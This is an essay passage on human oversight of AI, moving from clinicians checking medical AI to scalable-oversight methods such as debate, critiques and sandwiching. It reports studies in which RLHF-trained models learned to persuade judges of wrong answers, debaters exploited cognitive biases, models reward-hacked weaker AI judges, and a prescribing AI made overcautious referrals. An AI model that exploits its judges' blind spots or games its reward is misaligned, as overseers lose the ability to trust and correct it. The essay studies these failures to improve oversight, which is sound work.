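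It matters that the clinic measures each checker individually. *CARE* (2026) describes a small study in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original text and highlighted important content that the summaries had left out. One clinician highlighted 70% of the omitted content, another 63% and the third only 20%. When software flagged likely omissions, the figures rose to 71%, 76% and 33%. A hospital that knew only the average might think its checking was mediocre and not realize that two checkers were fairly good and one missed most of the omissions.

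Hospitals could also audit how well professionals work without AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study did. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. Such an audit can show that a skill is fading, but not how many of the AI's errors a doctor catches. Using recorded cases is safer than switching off helpful software for real patients.

### What disagreement can reveal

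Tracking how often professionals disagree with the AI takes little extra work, because the records already exist. Utah is trying this with an AI system, made by the company Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In the first phase, which began in January 2026, a doctor must approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

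In the other 9% of renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the case. This brought the share of renewals approved by at least one of the two physicians to 97%, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. As described, the second review covered only disputed cases, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician would also have to review some undisputed cases to find out how many bad renewals the first had approved.

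The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they might have had no way of knowing if it failed to ask about a new symptom. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, noted that the company had analysed the disagreements and rated none as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

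A high agreement rate can mean that the AI is good or that the check is weak. In the earlier example, the AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor catches 60% of its errors and overrides 3% of its correct answers, so she disagrees with it in 8.7% of cases. If her catch rate fell to 30%, she would disagree in 5.7%. The same would happen if she worked as before and the AI's error rate fell to about 4.7%. The hospital would see the same drop in disagreements either way, and would need cases with known answers to tell which had happened.

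*KnowBench* (2026) nevertheless uses acceptance to measure the quality of AI-drafted medical notes. In more than a million patient encounters, clinicians signed 97.99% of the draft content without changing it. The developer also uses acceptance as a training signal. In the Baltimore and Washington experiment, many physicians sent dangerously wrong drafts unedited. If clinicians sign some drafts without reading them closely, training on acceptance rewards the AI for errors they miss as well as for good writing.

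In the Utah pilot's second phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases, and the third phase will rely on random sampling. Patients whose cases aren't checked have to rely on what the sample shows about the system. If doctors checked 300 randomly chosen renewals and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, assuming they would have recognised any error they saw.

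*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, which they had learned about from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's AI pilots also included products from Legion, Nolla and August AI.

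A good agreement rate can also go out of date if the tool changes. In TechTarget's article, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after it is adopted, with less scrutiny than it first received. Reviewing physicians judged 31% of the Doctronic AI's referrals to them overcautious, and one of the company's founders says it can tune the system to approve more. The 91% figure would not necessarily apply to the retuned system.

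### Testing the whole arrangement

A screening programme can avoid depending on each radiologist's vigilance by testing radiologists and software together. If women do better under the combined arrangement, they have a reason to rely on it even if some radiologists trust the software too much. Their trust then depends more on the test results and less on the individual radiologist's competence and independence, on which the argument for delegated trust relies.

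The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also use the software's output while reading. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Sánchez gives the main results:

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
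|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, are especially important because they include many that the readers missed. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased them by nearly a fifth. The result counted as non-inferior, meaning that the trial ruled out an increase beyond a limit set in advance.

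These figures include the effects of automation bias. If the software led a radiologist to overlook a cancer and the woman developed symptoms before her next screening, that cancer counted against the AI group. The trial can't show that any particular reading was independent, but women in the AI group did at least as well on these measures, even though many had one reader instead of two.

The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is plausible, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly. Sánchez treats the effect on overdiagnosis as unknown.

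The MASAI result covers one version of the software, Transpara 1.7, used under particular rules by Swedish radiologists on Swedish women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both.

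The newer version looks better, and under MASAI's rules it would send more women with cancer to two readers. But the trial can't show how radiologists would respond to it. If they learned that examinations with low scores almost never showed cancer, they might look less carefully at them, and nobody else would read those examinations. A change in the patients or machines could also shift Transpara's scores, as happened with the Google system in London, and that would change how many women got a second reader.

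Repeating a trial of this size for every update would take years, and the software might change again before the trial finished. As a quicker check, a clinic could run each new version on stored mammograms from its own machines and count how many women it would send to two readers. The clinic could then plant errors to test whether radiologists still caught the new version's misses. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, but it would show which parts of the old result were still likely to hold.

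### Supervising a conversation from a distance

A radiologist can see the whole mammogram, regardless of the software's output. But when an AI system interviews a patient, the doctor who checks its work may have only the answers to the questions it asked. She can consider everything in the transcript and still miss something the patient never had a chance to mention.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested this kind of supervision in simulated consultations, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The AI system, g-AMIE, took the patient's history but was not allowed to give a diagnosis or individual advice. It then wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician later read these alongside the transcript, edited them and either approved the message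 or asked for a follow-up consultation. The physicians didn't know whether the AI or another clinician had done the interview.

Supervising the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or misremembered. Such errors were about as common in clinicians' notes, and they can affect a diagnosis. In one case, the AI overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

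But the physicians did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Going by the percentages in the paper, their edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, left it about as good in 43 and made it worse in 13. When they supervised other clinicians, their edits improved between a sixth and a fifth of the diagnoses. Independent evaluators judged that the physician had not edited the AI's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

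Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The physicians had no training in this kind of supervision, and some of their edits, such as advice to seek more urgent care, may have had benefits that the ratings didn't capture. The AI's diagnoses were also better to begin with, so edits had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. In interviews, physicians complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly. Direct contact would let them collect evidence that the AI had missed, although each call would use up some of the time saved.

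In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a later version of the system before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to interrupt if, for example, the patient was in distress or the conversation could lead to harm. Afterwards the physician corrected any errors with the patient. None of the seven supervising physicians had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true share that would need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

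Live supervision can catch an error before the patient acts on it, but it occupies one physician for the length of every conversation. The telehealth company Alan has tried a compromise, described by Vedadi and colleagues, in which a general practitioner has to rate each reply from its chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

Reviewing written work afterwards doesn't always save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. If a hospital's doctors start reviewing reports much faster than this kind of verification allows, they may have stopped verifying everything.

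People also find exhaustive checking unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Supervising physicians could likewise spend more time on the conversations where the AI is most likely to have gone wrong. But the hospital would first need evidence that it could identify those conversations, since no doctor would look closely at the rest.

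## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight

Companies that train AI models have much the same problem as a physician who supervises one, because they need people to judge work those people can't fully check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This works as long as people prefer the better answer. If they can't tell which is better, the training rewards whatever looks better to them, such as a confident tone.

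Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how the problem could grow if models write millions of lines of code that people can't follow. It could then become very difficult to tell whether the models are doing what their developers intended. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. In the best-known methods, AI helps the human judge, which puts her in a similar position to a radiologist using mammography software.

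### How the methods work in theory

Suppose an AI system has written a 2,000-line program that calculates drug doses for a hospital. One line treats weights in pounds as kilograms, so some patients would get more than twice the right dose. A reviewer with an hour to judge the program would probably not find that line without help.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one copy of a strong model argues that the program is safe, another copy argues that it isn't, and each can reply to the other. The critic can quote the line with the wrong unit, and its opponent then has to defend that line or change the subject. The judge only has to understand that one line to pick a winner, and training rewards the debater she picks. The theory is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so honest arguments will win more often and the models will learn to make them.

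With AI-written critiques, a model lists the faults in an answer, and the judge reads the list before rating the answer. Nobody replies to the critic, so the judge has to work out alone which faults are real. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Some newer methods combine critique with debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about that answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%.

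Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test such methods. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than one group of people but less than another. For instance, it might know more medicine than the general public but less than specialists. Non-experts judge or correct the model's answers with AI help, but without talking to a specialist. The researchers compare the results with the specialists' answers only at the end. If the non-experts come close, the same method might work on a model that knows more than any specialist.

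Suitable tasks are becoming scarcer. Ordinary physicians could not serve as the experts on the difficult cases where MAI-DxO far outscored them, so researchers would have to use the published diagnoses instead.

### What the methods assume about the judge

Debate and critiques depend on four assumptions about the person who judges:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. With AI help, the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.
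3. The judge's mistakes are not ones that the model can learn to exploit.
4. The judge's skill and attention last.

Checking is clearly easier than producing in some professional work. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and a doctor can use a blood test to rule out a diagnosis she would never have thought of. But when physicians reviewed interviews by Google's medical AI, their edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better, even though they had the full transcripts.

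Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends partly on how detectable they are. Debate and critiques are meant to make errors more detectable by showing the judge where to look. The safety net in the German screening programme does something similar, and its alerts led radiologists to many cancers in images they had first called clear. This is decent evidence that a specific objection helps a trained person who can check it by looking. It is weaker evidence that objections help when the judge cannot check them.

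Litigation is the closest any profession comes to a debate between AI systems. Opposing lawyers have exposed many of the citations that chatbots invented, and a judge can easily confirm that a citation is fake once a lawyer has pointed it out. However, in the Mississippi case, both sides had filed invented citations and neither exposed the other. Two copies of one model seem even more likely than two law firms to miss the same errors. And if both candidate answers in a debate are wrong, neither debater has a reason to say so.

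### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments were encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version of sandwiching. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model alone.

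In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. The judges' lack of access to the story stood in for a lack of expertise, but it is unusually easy to overcome, because a genuine quotation can settle the question. A layperson who reads a genuine quotation from a cardiology paper may still not know what follows from it.

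*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists several less encouraging results. Short debates did not help judges in the first experiments. When debaters have no hidden text to quote from, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. One recent study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

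Their own experiments involved 507 people and no hidden text. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and chose again. The researchers wanted to see whether debate could correct false beliefs, so about half the participants began with one about the general topic. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

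| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, with answers combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with more weight for confident voters | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. But the judges who read a debate began below 50%, so some of their improvement could have come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger if we include people from another condition, who read a debate alone before discussing it in a group. Together, 61.3% of these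 judges were right, which is very unlikely to be luck. The group discussion did not add to the gain.

Confidence was a useful but limited guide to accuracy. Judgments that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up just over a quarter of all judgments.

The evidence from professionals suggests two reasons for caution about AI-aided judges. First, Shi, Christ and colleagues found that help from AI can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching the AI's own errors. Second, the kind of help matters a great deal. The physicians in Pakistan and the British mammogram readers saw only one AI opinion, so their poor results apply well to oversight in which one model explains its own answer. They are weaker evidence against debate, because nobody was there to point out the planted errors or the missed cancers.

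### When the model learns from the judge's mistakes

A model in RLHF receives a reward whenever a judge accepts a wrong answer, so it can learn to give wrong answers that judges accept. Most medical software doesn't learn from errors that its checkers overlook. If a mammography product misses faint cancers and radiologists miss them too, the product doesn't become more likely to miss them.

In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with ordinary RLHF on questions about long texts and on programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were better at convincing people they were right but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 points on the programs.

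In a milder form of this problem, the model can improve while the judge becomes a worse safeguard. Suppose a judge catches 90% of plain errors but only 30% of errors expressed in technical jargon, and each round of training removes exactly the errors she catches. If 90 of 1,000 answers contain a plain error and 10 contain a jargon error, she catches 84 of the 100 errors, and the first round removes those 84.

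| | Plain errors | Jargon errors | Share of errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 84% |
| After one round | 9 | 7 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 4.9 | 39% |

The model now makes far fewer errors, and the judge is as skilled as before. But her catch rate has more than halved, because most of the remaining errors are the kind she misses. If the training also taught the model to use more jargon, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest it might, the number of jargon errors would rise instead of falling slowly.

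Debate should help here, because an opponent can translate the jargon. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style still sways people when there is an opponent. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side tried to exploit a bias in human judgment by making its arguments longer, filling them with jargon, using logical fallacies or playing on people's tendency to overweight early information. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The debaters could not invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and named a suspect as the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

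The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers measured this shift from the midpoint, so a suspect's chance of being named was about 17 points higher when his accuser used such a style than when the other side did. No single style had a clear effect by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical long-winded argument may have less effect. But they designed the styles by hand, whereas a model in training could try thousands of variations and keep the ones that won.

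Experiments that train models through debate have so far mostly used AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. Debate reduced the hacking, but accuracy plateaued below the level models reach when a program checks their answers. The researchers' explanation is that learning to convince a judge of the true solution seems much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. They expect models to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules of the debate restrict them.

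Studies of doctors provide little evidence about this assumption. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model whose written explanations misled laypeople about skin cancer had not been trained on those people's reactions. The developer of one note-writing system does use clinicians' acceptance as a training signal. If other medical companies do the same, studies of how well doctors catch errors today may overestimate how well they will catch them in the future.

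### Whether attention and skill last

The evidence on professionals' attention transfers better. Checkers tend to grow less vigilant as errors become rarer, and there is no obvious reason why people who rate a model's answers would be an exception. In the jargon example, the judge's catch rate fell from 84% to 39% on the assumption that her attention stayed the same, so a loss of vigilance would lower it further.

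It is less clear whether skill would fade, because the studies of endoscopists had conflicting results and did not measure how well people catch the AI's mistakes. A company could also replace its judges more easily than a hospital can replace its doctors, if people who have never done the work without AI can learn to judge it.

### When the judge is an AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so companies often have one model judge another, but AI judges have weaknesses too. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges that were weaker than the debaters, without giving them any beliefs beforehand. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4b from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

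Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. In one test, the researchers gave some of the seven judges on a panel a true belief and the others a false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion in 16.5% of cases and adopted one in 8.6%. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and adopted one in 27.8%. These results fit the earlier arithmetic on correlated errors.

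The capability gap between judge and model also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

### How an explanation can move the threshold

A judge can be wrong because she can't tell good work from bad, or because she is too quick to accept or reject it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals, separates these two problems. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *F* the share of correct answers she rejects. They are close to the catch rate and the false-override rate, except that a judge who rejects an answer doesn't have to supply a better one. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard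 deviations on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects an answer, and a lower number means she rejects more readily. For example, a judge who rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones has a sensitivity of 1.7 and a criterion of 0. A judge who rejects 95% of wrong answers and 48% of correct ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of −0.8, so she catches more errors only because she needs less evidence to reject an answer.

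In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method on five AI overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Half of the recommendations broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the "procedural trace", an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and some had a detailed account of each requirement. The most elaborate trace also claimed that the assistant had double-checked one requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement. The table combines the results for all five overseers in the version where the reviews did not name the restaurant.

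| Trace | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the double-checking claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers who saw a thorough-looking trace still caught almost every error, but they rejected many more correct recommendations. We might have expected such a trace to make them accept more bad work instead. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, changed little, so accuracy fell almost entirely because their criterion shifted toward rejection.

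Missing restaurant names were part of the cause. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, that reason disappeared and wrongful rejections fell sharply. But for three of the five overseers, wrongful rejections still became more common as the trace grew more detailed. The rate barely changed for the other two, both versions of Claude Opus. The worst of the first three, a Qwen model, averaged about 94% confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and about 95% when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence gave no useful warning of its errors.

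More suspicion can be worthwhile if missed errors are much worse than needless rejections. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, showing the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a needless rejection. Real systems are usually right more than half the time. If only 10% of recommendations were wrong, reviewers shown the detailed trace would catch one or two more errors per 1,000 recommendations but make about 190 more needless rejections, so a missed error would have to be about 135 times as bad.

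The study had no human judges, so we can't tell whether people would react in the same way. It also always showed the overseer the evidence of the error. A persuasive trace might do more harm where the error is hard to see, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

When the British mammogram readers used the software, they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. They seem, at least in part, to have become less ready to recall women rather than worse at seeing cancer. If so, a clinic could try to correct this by adjusting the threshold for recall, which is easier than retraining every reader.

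### Judging safety research

Some companies hope that AI will do much of the research on making AI safe. Somebody then has to judge that research, which often has no answer that a computer can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between research proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers in groups of four each scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test keeps only confident judgments in which the two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, leaving 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so in 77%. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable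 from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, who could talk to a colleague before settling on a score, while the models could not. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the website LessWrong, one of its creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions.

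Researchers agreed 53% of the time before any discussion, which is the more worrying number for human oversight. Two people who each pick the better proposal 62% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would agree about that often. One expert's first impression of a safety proposal may therefore be a very weak signal to train a model on. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised agreement to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it further. But colleagues who have talked to each other, or who trained in the same small field, may agree because they share the same mistakes.

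### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Oversight researchers have some advantages over hospitals. They can plant as many errors as they like, show the same case to a hundred judges, and repeat it with one detail changed. No patient is waiting, so they can also pay people to take their time. Liu and colleagues' participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech, whereas the German radiologists typically spent only seconds on a mammogram tagged "normal". Some failures in medicine come from hurry and routine, which a company could avoid if it was willing to pay.

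Also, most of the people in these experiments were recruited online for a few dollars, so their results may understate what trained judges could do. The studies of doctors suggest that training helps, but not that it solves the problem.

Benk and Sokol point out that matching trust to an AI system's reliability requires somebody who can tell whether its answers were correct. Doctors eventually learn many of the right answers, as when a missed cancer grows and the woman comes back. Chatrath and colleagues could work out how much human review each clinical system needed because they had a correct answer for every case. Nobody has such an answer for a proposal to prevent a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet, and if a judge wrongly approves the proposal, the error may be discovered only when the accident happens.

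Oversight researchers get around this by using tasks with known answers, such as detective stories and mathematics, and hoping that the results carry over. The results are less likely to carry over if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Relying on planted errors also makes this less likely, because they include only the kinds of errors researchers thought of. Suppose the company in the earlier example tested its judge with planted errors in the original proportions, nine plain ones for every one in jargon. After two rounds of training, it would still record a catch rate of 84%, although the judge was catching only 39% of the model's actual errors. To notice the difference, the company would have to keep collecting the model's recent errors, and it would need someone who could find the ones the judge missed.
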